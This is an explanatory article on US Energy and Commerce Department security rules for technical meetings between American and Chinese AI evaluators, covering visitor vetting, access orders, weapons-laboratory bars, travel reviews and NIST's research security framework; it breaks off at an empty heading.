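# Security protocols for technical meetings with scientists from rival states

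## What are these protocols meant to protect?

Security protocols for technical meetings are the precautions a government takes when its scientists meet counterparts from a rival state. In the United States they include checks on who attends, limits on what participants may say, export-control reviews, specially prepared laptops and phones, and briefings before and after. The Energy Department applies them at its laboratories, some of which do nuclear weapons work and others open science. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, has its own protocols. Both agencies try to allow scientific exchange while withholding what the other government should not get.

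Suppose five American AI evaluators plan to meet five Chinese evaluators for two days. AI evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities and for the strength of their safeguards. They give a model a set of tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or answering a question that its maker has trained it to refuse. They then score the results and often compare them with what people, or earlier models, can do. The ten want to discuss how to measure "uplift", which is how much an AI model adds to what a person could do without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for public comment, covers the same subject ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the federal government's term for AI). Nothing on the agenda is classified. Such a meeting is plausible, since Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that Washington and Beijing agreed in September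 2026 to establish a dialogue on AI.

The FBI, the intelligence community under the Director of National Intelligence, and the security and counterintelligence offices of the Energy and Commerce Departments are responsible for asking what could still go wrong. Counterintelligence means detecting and blocking spying by foreign governments, including spying through scientific contacts. These agencies remain concerned even when a meeting involves no secrets. In *Safeguarding International Science Research Security Framework*, NIST's guide to the subject, Strouse, Wood and colleagues (2025) argue that economic and industrial espionage has increasingly replaced the Cold War contest over state secrets. They say that competitor countries now seek unclassified proprietary information and even basic science, and that China, Russia and Iran are the most capable of these countries. This is their judgement,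 and they give no count of cases, but it explains why a meeting with an entirely unclassified agenda still gets a security review.

### Four routes of loss

One of the Chinese guests may arrive with an intelligence task. The guest could be a professional spy, or a genuine evaluator whose employer expects a written report on the Americans and who may have had little choice about it. Security staff vet visitors to guard against this. They look into each visitor's career and affiliations and ask for an indices check, a search of US intelligence and law-enforcement records for information about a named foreign visitor. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), the order that governs visits to its sites, generally requires a completed check before a Chinese citizen gets access. But the check can only find what is already in the records, so a researcher with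 an unremarkable past who received instructions last week will pass it.

Information can also leak through ordinary conversation. Counterintelligence officers call it elicitation when someone draws out useful information this way on purpose. At the imagined meeting, a guest might start with NIST's public draft and ask how the Americans set the difficulty of their tasks, then whether the newest models have made those tasks too easy, and then whose model it was. Each question follows naturally from the one before, and an American who answers the last has given away a test result that its owner may never have published. Five guests who each learn a fragment can combine them later. Scientists can also reveal such information without anyone trying to elicit it, because they like to talk about their work.

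To guard against this, the protocols require limits on subject matter to be set before anyone travels and participants to be briefed on them. Strouse and colleagues put an export control manager on the team that reviews a proposed collaboration, to determine whether US technology, technical data or software would be transferred and whether that would need a licence. They also want staff to have training that covers counterintelligence at least once a year. This route is the hardest to close because no equipment enforces a limit on conversation, so the limit depends on participants remembering it even when they are tired.

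The protocols also protect devices and the data on them. An evaluator's everyday laptop may hold test questions, unpublished scores and log-in details for models that companies have not released. Someone could copy its contents in a hotel room, infect it through a shared slide file or read its traffic on the conference network. They could also use a phone on the table as a microphone. To guard against this, the agency issues a clean device, a laptop or phone that holds no sensitive data, for one trip or meeting, and technicians inspect or wipe it afterwards. If the meeting takes place in the United States, the concern shifts towards the visitors' own equipment and the host's network. Strouse and colleagues assign an information security officer to judge what access to computer systems a collaboration would open up. Technical measures come closest to a full solution here, because a clean device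 has no sensitive data to steal.

Finally, even at a harmless meeting, participants learn each other's names and e-mail addresses, and some become friendly. Months later an American participant may get a request to review a paper, an invitation to give a paid lecture, or an infected attachment that the recipient opens because the sender is familiar. Some approaches are more formal, such as foreign governments' talent recruitment programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes these programs as one way those governments exploit the openness of US research, and federal rules bar participation in some of them. As precautions, participants are debriefed after the meeting and must report later contacts that seem odd. The Department of Energy likewise requires hosts of foreign visitors to report suspicious activity. The risk lasts for years,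 and reducing it depends on scientists being willing to report people they have come to like.

None of these precautions can replace another. Wiping a laptop, for example, does not prevent a careless answer over dinner. A security office therefore has reason to object if any of the four is missing, however good the other three are. The rules also protect the Americans. Strouse and colleagues warn that organizations without an effective program risk breaking US law, and that both the agency and individual employees can face enforcement.

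### Levels of information

The harm a leak does depends on what leaks. "Unclassified" covers four of the five levels below.

| Level | What it is | At a meeting with Chinese evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Classified | Information whose release, in the judgement of an authorized official, would damage national security | Excluded altogether |
| Controlled unclassified | Information below that threshold that a law, regulation or government-wide policy still tells agencies to protect, such as weaknesses in a federal computer system | Excluded unless the responsible agency releases it |
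| Export-controlled | Technology, technical data or software on the government's control lists | Allowed only if the rules require no licence for China, or the government has granted one |
| Proprietary | Information that belongs to a company, such as test scores for a model it has not released | Allowed only with the owner's consent |
| Public | Published papers, open test sets, openly released models | Free to discuss |

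The levels overlap. A company's unpublished test method can be both proprietary and export-controlled, and an agency that receives a copy may also have to handle it as controlled unclassified information. Classified material is in some ways the easiest to deal with because it is marked and stays on separate systems. The middle levels cause more trouble at a meeting because evaluators carry much of that knowledge in memory, where no marking separates a company's secret from a similar published result.

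### Open research and its guardians

Two presidential documents place competing demands on this arrangement. The older one came out of an argument about the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration believed that American science was helping to strengthen the Soviet military, and they called for tighter controls on technology transfer, including scientists' papers and face-to-face meetings. The National Academies examined the controls in 1982 and reported growing concern among scientists that the controls would slow research and so harm the country they were supposed to protect.

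President Reagan settled the matter, largely in the scientists' favor, with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, and which is therefore also largely free of export controls. Under the directive, the results should be widely available, and classification is the proper way to restrict them when national security requires it. An agency concerned about an unclassified paper thus has to classify the work or leave it alone, unless a statute gives it some other power.

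The second document is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued on January 14, 2021, to strengthen the protection of government-supported research against "foreign government interference and exploitation". It left the older directive in place and required researchers to disclose more about their outside ties, agencies to oversee and enforce the rules, and research institutions to run security programs. As the Congressional Research Service explains, classification and export controls restrict information, whereas research security policy focuses on risks in the relationships and behavior of the people doing the research. A scientist who hides a paid post at a foreign university can therefore break the rules even if all the results of the work are published online.

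There is disagreement over whether the 1985 bargain still makes sense. According to the Congressional Research Service, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, concluded in 2024 that the bargain's principles remain valid. JASON also listed what has changed since 1985: civilian innovation matters far more to military performance, academic research is closer to commercial use, and China competes with the United States in a way that the Soviet economy never did. Critics add that joint work may favor China if Chinese partners do not share their own data in return. But restrictions that slow American research also harm security, and Strouse and colleagues say that too much caution leads to lost influence over research and industry standards.

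The 1985 directive gives the ten evaluators good protection when they discuss published test methods. But much of an American evaluator's valuable knowledge comes from work on companies' models, under terms that keep the details private. Because nobody intends to publish those details, they fall outside fundamental research, however scientific they look.

### The American institutions

The choice of building affects who can attend a meeting. Three of the Energy Department's laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and maintain nuclear weapons. A December 2024 law closes them to citizens and agents of four "covered foreign nations": China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The department's order on foreign access calls this an absolute prohibition, with exceptions only for areas open to the general public and for case-by-case waivers, which require a senior official to certify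 to Congress that the visit serves national security.

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, about an hour's drive from Livermore, does unclassified science, much of it at large shared facilities that outside researchers apply to use. The 2024 prohibition does not cover it, and a Chinese citizen can enter once the ordinary reviews are complete. The order also lightens one of those reviews for outside researchers using shared facilities at laboratories without a weapons mission. A two-day meeting at Livermore would need a waiver for each of the five Chinese guests, while at Berkeley they would only have to wait for the ordinary reviews.

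NIST's mission is to promote US innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. It has no weapons to guard, and it routinely works with foreign scientists. The five Americans would most likely come from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI evaluation body.

CAISI has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025, when the Commerce Department also adjusted its priorities, as SSTI reported. The second change followed an executive order of September 29, 2026. The order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" from then on but leaves earlier documents unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). NIST's official page is now titled *Center for Advancing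 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, although a news item further down still uses "CAISI".

The two halves of the mandate on that page are a little awkward to combine at a meeting with Chinese colleagues. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses "adversary" systems, including for backdoors and other hidden malicious behavior. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and GLM-5.2, from another Chinese company, Z.ai, later that year. In a March briefing, NIST (2026) listed tracking the AI competition with China and protecting US AI from adversaries among the center's focus areas. Abroad, CAISI is meant to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and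 help ensure US dominance of international standards.

So the Americans would arrive at the meeting with information about US models that companies had shared voluntarily and could stop sharing after a leak. They would also know where Chinese models had failed their tests and how the tests had found the failures, which would interest a Chinese developer a good deal.

### The Chinese evaluators

China has no single agency that matches CAISI. The closest is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). At CnAISDA's launch, DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described it as apparently the government's equivalent of other countries' AI safety institutes. Its Chinese name describes it, more accurately, as a research network. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace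 it to a group of prominent Chinese experts and expect domestic obstacles and geopolitical tension to shape what it can do. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also describes obstacles to CnAISDA turning its ambition into influence.

Eight organizations founded the association in February 2025, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. Two are universities, Peking and Tsinghua. Four are research organizations, namely the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The other two, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, are research institutes under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. A delegation of five could therefore include a university professor,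 a laboratory engineer and someone who in effect works for a ministry. An American security office would want to know each delegate's employer, which can't be determined from the association's name on an invitation.

The association was active in July 2026, and some of its members do hands-on testing work. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) describes a workshop the association held in Shanghai that month. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, presented his team's safety benchmarks and its work on automating evaluations, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scheme for grading how mature an AI system's safety measures are. More than 70 people attended, including members of a US delegation to the World AI Conference, whom the institute's account does not name.

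## How does the Energy Department decide which foreign scientists may take part?

The Energy Department decides under DOE Order 142.3C, which its deputy secretary signed on March 31, 2026. The order covers foreign nationals who want unclassified access to the department's sites, information or technologies. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, but the order would apply to the evaluators' meeting if an Energy Department laboratory hosted it or supplied unpublished information for it.

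Contractors run most of the laboratories, so Order 142.3C binds a laboratory once the department has written it into that laboratory's contract. The department added it to the contract for Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, on April 2, 2026, according to the list of directives in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. In August the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives, according to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026). Fermilab's list includes the August changes and still shows the order in force.

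Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short-term visits to the laboratories in fiscal year 2025, or roughly 37 a week, according to department data cited by Senators Mike Lee and Tom Cotton, who want much tighter limits. Their letter appears in *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, published by Senator Lee's office. The letter also included figures of about 2,100 jobs held by Chinese nationals and more than 5,000 uses of shared facilities, in person or remotely, according to IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026). All these figures predate the current order.

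### Who needs approval

A foreign national is anyone without US citizenship or nationality, including green card holders. Dual citizens of the US and another country are exempt. "Access" means entering a site or using the department's information or technologies, including remotely.

The order then sorts people by country. Nationals of a "country of risk" need extra review, and Berkeley Lab's *International Travel* lists five such countries: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus. A foreign national counts as a national of one of these countries if he or she was born there, is a citizen of it, or works for or represents an organization based there. This includes a Canadian citizen born in Chengdu and a German employed by a Beijing institute. If someone has ties to several countries, the rules for the most restricted one apply.

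Suppose that Berkeley invites one of the five Chinese guests, an engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, to a two-day meeting that starts on Monday, March 1, 2027.

### From request to closeout

The engineer's host at Berkeley begins by submitting an access request. In it, the host must identify the information or technology involved, the areas of the site the engineer would enter, the reason for the visit, the department program it would advance, and the dates. The host must also flag any sensitive subject, meaning an unclassified topic that the department restricts, for example because of export controls. Approval for a Chinese national can last two years at most.

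Nationals of countries of risk also complete a supplemental questionnaire. Ison's *Protecting American Innovation* (2026), a department official's testimony to a House committee, describes it as new with this version of the order. The engineer must give ten years of work history without gaps, a current supervisor's contact details, all degrees, passport numbers and any other names used. If the engineer finished a doctorate within the past ten years, the form asks for the adviser's contact details too. It also asks for:

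- every published paper, with the names of coauthors
- the journals for which the engineer has reviewed papers in the past ten years
- all patents
- any money from the government of a country of risk in the past seven years, including through talent recruitment programs
- any service in such a government's military, intelligence or security bodies
- any immediate family members who work for such a government

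Many Chinese AI evaluators work at public institutions, so they would have to answer yes to the question about government money. The order does not disqualify them for that answer, which reviewers weigh with everything else. The questionnaire gives reviewers leads that a name search might miss, such as a coauthor at a military university, but it depends on visitors to answer truthfully. Visitors certify that their information is true and face penalties under US law if they lie, though that threat is weaker once they have returned to China.

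Staff enter the request and the questionnaire into the Foreign Access Central Tracking System (FACTS), a national database that only US citizens may use. The entry also serves as the request for an indices check, which the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence coordinates with other agencies. The Director of National Intelligence and the FBI Director provide the information, which includes any criminal history or evidence of espionage, according to the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*.

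Because a Chinese national cannot get access until the check is complete, the Department of Energy recommends filing at least 45 days ahead, which for the March meeting means January 15. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days, which means December 31, and according to its August 2026 guidance, reviews take almost that long. Congress has stated its opinion that background reviews for the weapons laboratories should take no more than 15 days, but this has no legal force. Under the Berkeley Lab guidance, hosts cannot speed up a review for anyone from a sensitive country, a wider group that includes all the countries of risk. However, the order allows a counterintelligence officer to give an opinion in place of the completed check, but only if the head of the department's field office and the senior counterintelligence officer agree that circumstances are exceptional.

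A completed check stays valid for two years, so the engineer could return in 2028 without another one. The engineer would still need a new approval, because Berkeley submits a separate request for the dates of each visit. Approval at Berkeley does not cover visits to other laboratories.

Meanwhile, other reviews take place. Each laboratory's security plan must provide for an export-control and technology-transfer review, which includes deciding whether the visit requires an export licence. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Frequently Asked Questions*, written for the previous version of the order, explains that the department leaves the content of export-control rules to the agencies that issue them, chiefly the Commerce and State Departments. A local counterintelligence officer advises on every request from a national of a country of risk. The officer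 must consult a tiered list of "organizations of concern", which the department considers an intelligence risk, so an engineer's employer can raise concerns even when the engineer's own record does not. According to Ison, the department has also introduced a new framework for assessing the threat visitors pose, though his testimony gives no scoring criteria.

Only a US citizen may approve the request. The head of the field office holds this authority and can delegate it to the laboratory director. The director can delegate it to another US citizen on the staff but remains accountable for the decision, and nobody can delegate it further. At Berkeley, the local counterintelligence office does a final review and signs off before the visitor may enter. The order has a separate procedure for when the approving official and the counterintelligence officer disagree.

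Before access is approved, the laboratory has to consider any new information. If new information arrives after access has begun, the laboratory has 30 days to continue, suspend or revoke the access, and another 45 days to settle a suspension. Those periods suit a researcher who stays for a year, but a two-day meeting would be over long before the deadline, so nearly all the protection has to come from the checks beforehand.

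Finally, staff close out the request in FACTS within 15 days of the last day of access, which is March 17 for this meeting. They record the actual dates and whether the visit was completed, cancelled or denied, or whether the visitor failed to appear. They can add comments, but the order does not require them to describe what people discussed.

Foreign officials can get in with less scrutiny. The Secretary of Energy and other senior officials may host representatives of a foreign government at headquarters for up to a day and can ask to suspend the advance reviews. Staff then have one working day after the visit to record the visitors. If the host office shows that the visit is a matter of protocol, a Chinese vice minister could enter headquarters with fewer checks than the engineer would face at Berkeley.

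### Restricted areas of research

The procedure becomes much harder if the engineer wants access to a restricted area of research. The department identifies these areas in its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging fields that it considers worth protecting but that classification and export controls don't cover. Ison said the matrix includes AI and quantum information science and that the department updated it in 2026. The matrix restricts only some topics within a field, so the wording of the meeting's agenda matters.

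The Department of Energy requires what it calls an enhanced review when a request involves a national of a country of risk and a restricted topic. The laboratory first needs the head of the field office to agree to go ahead, or the request stops. The laboratory then writes a justification that clearly explains why the access would benefit the United States. This is a harder test than the ordinary one, which requires only a reason and a department program that the visit would advance. Senior officials responsible for the program and for the laboratory then say whether they concur, and an Under Secretary or a designee makes the final decision.

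Before the decision, the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence must complete "specialized enhanced vetting". Its staff use the questionnaire to run a deeper background check, including the indices check, with partners in the intelligence community. The shortcut for exceptional circumstances is also slower in these cases, because it is unavailable until 60 days after the request enters FACTS.

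Outside researchers can skip the enhanced review at most shared facilities outside the weapons laboratories. This exemption would help a Chinese chemist who needs time on an X-ray source, but not the engineer, who is coming to talk.

A clause that could matter more for AI evaluators lets an Under Secretary grant "broad approvals" for whole categories of these restricted requests. The order gives the example of requests supported under government-to-government agreements and consistent with National Security Council guidance. If the AI dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 led to such an agreement, an Under Secretary could approve all Chinese delegates to the dialogue's technical sessions on a named set of topics. The laboratories would then not need a separate decision from the department's leadership for each delegate.

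The clause, however, applies only to the enhanced review. A different paragraph requires a completed indices check for every national of a country of risk, so on that wording each delegate would still need one. The order also does not specify how much of the enhanced vetting a broad approval could replace. A broad approval cannot give delegates access to a weapons laboratory, because a statute bars it.

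### The weapons laboratories

The bar on Chinese citizens at the weapons laboratories comes from section 3112 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025. It also covers nuclear weapons production plants and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. It took effect on April 15, 2025, and is now a permanent part of the U.S. Code. Staff must apply it before anything else in the order. Belarus is a country of risk but not a covered foreign nation, so the bar does not apply to its citizens, who go through the ordinary reviews at Livermore.

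The law is somewhat narrower than the order that carries it out. Under the U.S. Code, the bar applies to facilities, or parts of them, that directly support the work of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons. The department may still admit permanent residents of the United States, as well as people taking part in information exchanges on nonproliferation or counterterrorism under a treaty or another legally binding agreement. Ambrose (2024) reported in *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* that the statement accompanying the bill allowed for dividing up places such as the National Ignition Facility, Livermore's giant laser, which is used for both weapons work and basic science.

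The order's paragraph on the bar contains none of these refinements and closes "any facility" of the three laboratories, except areas open to the general public. A department can be stricter than a statute requires, so a host who relied on one of the statutory exceptions would first need the department's lawyers to agree. For the evaluators, the exception for information exchanges would in any case require a binding agreement, not just a political understanding to hold a dialogue.

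That leaves the waiver. The Secretary of Energy, or the NNSA Administrator for NNSA's facilities, can grant one for a named individual. At least 30 days before the visit, Congress must receive a certification that:

- admitting the person is in the national security interest of the United States
- the visit will reveal no classified or restricted nuclear weapons data to the person
- the department has consulted other relevant agencies about reducing the risks
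- the background review found no previously unreported tie to a covered nation's military or intelligence organizations

A past military post would not violate the last condition, which concerns concealment, unless the engineer had not disclosed it. In that case a waiver would be ruled out, however useful the visit. Even with a waiver, the engineer would have to go through the indices check, and the host rules and the site's security plan would still apply.

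Waivers have been rare. After the law passed, NNSA reviewed the covered people who worked at its facilities or sought access to them. According to Ison, those at the three laboratories lost access, except for three people who received waivers. He mentioned no waiver for a short visit by a newcomer. A laboratory that wanted to bring in five Chinese evaluators for two days would have to request five waivers, more than Ison reported for all three laboratories combined.

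Some members of Congress want to extend the bar to all 17 national laboratories, including Berkeley. *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (Kredo, 2026) describes a pending bill, the GATE Act, that would also add Cuba to the list of countries. Entry would require clearance from both the Energy Department and the FBI, and Congress would have to be told of each waiver within 30 days. The bill's supporters argue that thousands of visits and jobs a year expose the laboratories, their staff and their research topics to a rival government. The department prefers stricter controls where the risk is highest, and Ison warned in his testimony that blanket prohibitions could harm American science. If the bill passed in that form, a meeting at Berkeley would need an exception for each guest, much as one at Livermore does now.

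### Hosts and escorts

Every foreign visitor has a host, who is responsible for the visitor's activities on the site. The host must be an employee of the department or one of its contractors, and must know the field well enough to understand what the visitor will be doing. An administrator who cannot tell a published test method from an unpublished one would not qualify to host the engineer. Neither would anyone from CAISI, which is part of a different department. To hold its meeting at Berkeley, CAISI would have to find a Berkeley employee who understood AI evaluation and was willing to host.

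Nationality also limits who may host. Nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism may not host any foreign national. Nationals of countries of risk may not host anyone from a country of risk or from any other country on the department's sensitive list. A Chinese citizen on Berkeley's staff therefore cannot host the engineer, but a colleague born in China who has become a US citizen can, because US citizens are not foreign nationals under the order.

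The order requires only that the number of visitors per host be reasonable. Berkeley Lab's *Hosting Foreign National Assignees, Users and Visitors* (2025) limits a host to 20 foreign visitors on site at a time or 30 foreign affiliates, who stay longer, and limits a day-to-day supervisor to 10 outside users of shared facilities. Large meetings can have several hosts. Staff audit the numbers every month. Five Chinese evaluators would be well within one host's limit, though even five may be too many if the host has to listen to five technical conversations at once.

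Berkeley requires hosts to be career employees, to take a training course, and to be on site during the visit or name a substitute. Hosts must tell visitors the conditions of their access and warn them that false documents can lead to removal. Counterintelligence officers brief and debrief hosts and escorts. Under the order, each site's security plan sets when a visitor needs an escort. The escort's job is to keep the visitor out of places and systems that the approval does not cover.

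### One evaluator in five settings

The same engineer could meet the same laboratory staff in several ways, and the rules differ a good deal from one to the next.

| Setting | Rule that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visit to Livermore | Weapons-laboratory bar | Public areas only, unless the engineer has a waiver |
| Visit to Berkeley | Full access procedure | Entry after completed checks; an Under Secretary decides if the topic is restricted |
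| Public conference | Exemption for public events | No access request |
| Meeting in Geneva | Exemption for unclassified activities abroad | No access request; travel rules apply to the American staff |
| Video call | Remote use of information counts as access | Access request, unless the information itself is exempt |

The conference exemption applies only to public events. An event counts as public only if it includes only releasable information, takes place somewhere the public can go, and lets members of the public attend. An invitation-only workshop for ten evaluators doesn't qualify, even if every slide is already online, because the public can't attend. The exemption also doesn't cover everything that happens around an event. If a Berkeley scientist took the engineer aside and explained an unpublished test method, it would be hard to call that part of a public event.

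It is less clear whether the access program covers a closed workshop in a San Francisco hotel. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that the program does not currently affect off-site events. But the order exempts only public events and activities outside the United States, and its definition of access includes using department information anywhere. A careful host would check with the laboratory's security office before booking the room.

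Order 142.3C exempts unclassified events and activities outside the United States, so it requires no questionnaire or indices check for the engineer in Geneva. The remaining rules apply to the Americans. The Department of Energy's *Official Travel* (2026), an order of August 5, requires travelers to enter their trip in a tracking system at least 30 days before departure and to get approval from the department and clearance from the US embassy in the country they will visit. The system alerts the counterintelligence and nonproliferation offices. The counterintelligence office may choose to brief federal employees who will meet people from sensitive countries, whatever the destination. Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, which run their own comparable approval processes.

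Under the travel order, the approval a meeting needs also depends on where it is held. Staff must check a proposed trip against the Science and Technology Risk Matrix if the destination is a country of risk. To discuss a restricted topic in Beijing, they would need an Under Secretary's approval. Switzerland is not a country of risk, so that requirement does not apply to the same conversation with the same engineer in Geneva. Two other provisions partly make up for this. Travelers need fresh approval if they add a restricted topic to the agenda, and the counterintelligence office must set up procedures for reviewing trips that involve people from sensitive countries. Export controls and the rules on classified information also apply abroad. Even so, a meeting in Geneva involves less vetting of the Chinese guest and relies more on the Americans' preparation and discretion. That helps organizers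 who are short of time, but it gives a security agency a reason to prefer Berkeley.

If Berkeley staff use the video call to share unpublished test results that belong to the department, the engineer is seeking remote access and needs an approved request, with the same questionnaire and check as for a visit. No request is necessary if the subject is not sensitive and the information is already public, or if the laboratory has documented that it will publish the information and share it broadly. According to the department's answers on the previous version of the order, "documented" means that the laboratory has taken and recorded a specific step to release the material. A scientist's intention to write a paper some day would not be enough. The order does not cover a call to set dates and book hotels.

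Two further exemptions might cover a call between governments. The first lets headquarters offices and the laboratory staff who support them exchange information remotely in direct support of the department's work on nonproliferation, counterproliferation or counterterrorism. A call about whether AI models help people make nuclear or biological weapons could qualify if a headquarters office ran it, but not if a laboratory held the call on its own. The second exemption covers joint projects that the department sponsors under an international agreement, but only for information that the project generates and the partners have agreed to share. A US-Chinese project on AI evaluation could use this exemption once both governments had signed such an agreement.

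In both the statute and the order, the bar on the weapons laboratories applies to admission to facilities, so it does not by itself forbid a video call with Livermore staff. The engineer could speak with a Livermore scientist by video, after an approved request or under one of the exemptions, but would still need a waiver to meet in that scientist's office.

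## How does NIST judge a visitor, a trip or a joint project?

CAISI could also host the meeting at NIST's headquarters in Gaithersburg, Maryland. A Commerce Department order, rather than the Energy Department's, would then govern the Chinese evaluators' entry. NIST's research security framework would guide the decision whether to hold the meeting.

The order binds staff, but the framework does not. Strouse and colleagues present the framework, which NIST revised in November 2025, as guidance for government agencies, universities and companies, and they expect each organization to adapt it. A reviewer who departs from it does not in itself break a rule, but NIST employees must also obey export-control law and the agency's internal policies on travel and publication.

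### The binding order

The Department of Commerce sets the rules on entry in Department Administrative Order 207-12, *Foreign Access Management Program* (2021). The order covers every part of the department, which still lists the June 2021 version as current. It sorts foreign nationals mainly by length of stay, with special rules for citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, which do not include China.

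| | Visitor | Guest |
|---|---|---|
| Length of access | 14 days or fewer in 12 months | 15 days or more in 12 months |
| Notice | One full business day | 30 calendar days |
| Minimum background check | None | FBI fingerprint and name checks and an immigration check, or a fuller investigation for people who have lived in the US long enough |
| Who endorses the request | A sponsor | A sponsor, the sponsor's supervisor and a senior official |
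| Escort | Continuous escort or observation, except in open areas and at public events | The same, though guests can get permission to move around their own workspace alone |

The engineer from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who could not enter Berkeley until an indices check was complete, would count as a visitor at Gaithersburg. The sponsor would send the local security office a form with the engineer's name, date and place of birth, passport number, citizenship, employer and reason for coming. The form has no questions about publications, government money or relatives. The security office considers the visitor's nationality, what the visitor could see or hear, and whether the visit needs an export licence. If the office refuses the visit, a senior NIST official can appeal to the department's Director for Security, who decides whether the benefits justify the risk.

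One business day is very little time for a security agency to look into five Chinese evaluators. CAISI could solve this by sending the names two months ahead. The security office could also ask for an "agency check", which resembles an indices check. The order defines this check but does not require it for visitors.

The sponsor must be a US citizen who works for the department and takes yearly training on signs of espionage. CAISI could therefore choose one of its own staff as sponsor, which it could not do at Berkeley. The sponsor has to keep the visitors away from anything not meant for release, control their use of phones and laptops near such material, and report suspicious behavior immediately. The security staff may debrief the sponsor afterwards.

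Seven two-day meetings a year would use up a visitor's 14 days. A standing working group could pass the limit sooner, because the order counts every day from the start of participation in a non-public activity to its end. Its Chinese members would then become guests and need the fuller checks. Officials of vice-ministerial rank or higher who come for policy talks are exempt, but the staff they bring are not.

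### Visiting researchers, travel and joint work

The order covers only who may enter a building. The framework's reviews help a manager decide whether a contact is worthwhile, and they also apply to meetings held elsewhere, such as in a Geneva hotel.

NIST reviews visiting researchers who will work there for a time, in person or remotely, so this review would matter if the meeting led to an exchange of staff. The host, the host's managers and most of the core review team meet in person to review a candidate from a "country of concern", NIST's term for a group of countries that includes China. They look at the candidate's employers, degrees and funding. They give more weight to a current post than to an old one, and more to graduate study than to an undergraduate degree, because graduate students are more likely to have worked on a university's defense research. Reviewers prefer candidates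 who came through open competition and treat an unsolicited approach as a possible attempt to gain access. NIST reviews each researcher again at least once a year.

Travel reviews cover video calls as well as trips. Staff submit the form at least three days before they have to commit, with the title and abstract of any talk so that reviewers can check for unpublished findings. Unknown listeners are a particular concern on calls. NIST also has a travel checklist that covers devices, conversation and reporting. The framework's flow chart for travel starts with a request to visit a country of concern, in person or virtually, but its warning signs include hosts from such a country wherever the event is. A meeting in Geneva organized by a Chinese institute should therefore also get a review.

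NIST reviews joint projects at the start and again before publication. At the start, the partners must agree to publish all the results of fundamental research. Before publication, NIST checks the authors again, since they may have changed. It can stop a paper that contains export-controlled information, that would help a rival's military technology, or whose authors have clear ties to a "malign" talent program, which a foreign government runs to acquire technology or unpublished data. A joint paper by CAISI and the Chinese evaluators on measuring uplift would need this second review even if the meeting had gone well.

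Reviewers treat an event as a warning sign if it is bilateral with an organization from a country of concern, or if it is private or invitation-only. Strouse and colleagues worry that a single foreign partner may steer the work towards a gap in its own military or commercial technology, which an American then unknowingly helps fill. They see significantly less risk in multinational projects, which often address a problem that many countries share. Private events are also harder to check because reviewers depend largely on what the host tells them, whereas a public conference offers sources such as a website, a program and a list of organizers.

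This preference is reasonable, but Strouse and colleagues offer no data for it, and it has drawbacks for AI evaluators. A multinational meeting involves more people to vet. A public meeting would be a poor place to discuss how to test whether a model helps with a biological weapon, since a malicious listener could use the details. A closed meeting of ten named people is at least easy to supervise.

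### How the review team decides

Besides its export-control and computer-security members, the research security team needs people who know research, counterintelligence and international work. Its leader is a scientist whom the director appoints. The team needs a quorum for an in-person review, and the host, the host's supervisor and a representative of NIST's leadership must also attend. Everyone present then votes, including those on the host's side, and the team tries to reach a consensus on one of three outcomes:

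- **Concur:** the activity can go ahead.
- **Concur with provisos:** it can go ahead if the host and the host's managers accept certain conditions and carry them out.
- **Non-concur:** it should not go ahead. The team leader must consult the director, or someone the director has chosen, before making this final.

The framework sets no voting threshold and does not explain what happens if one member disagrees. It is also unclear who makes the final decision, because one chapter gives it to the team leader while another describes the team's view as a recommendation to management. Management would probably want to decide on a politically sensitive meeting. Staff can appeal a refusal through the leader's regular reports to a senior NIST official.

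Typical provisos include training in operations security, which means preventing an adversary from inferring sensitive facts from harmless ones. The team can also require a check of the rooms and neighboring workspaces, an outside funder's consent, closer monitoring of computer use, more frequent reviews, and limits on what the foreign participant may see. It can order staff to isolate the most valuable technology. For a two-day meeting, training, a checked room and a narrow agenda would do more than computer monitoring or frequent reviews.

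### The risk matrix

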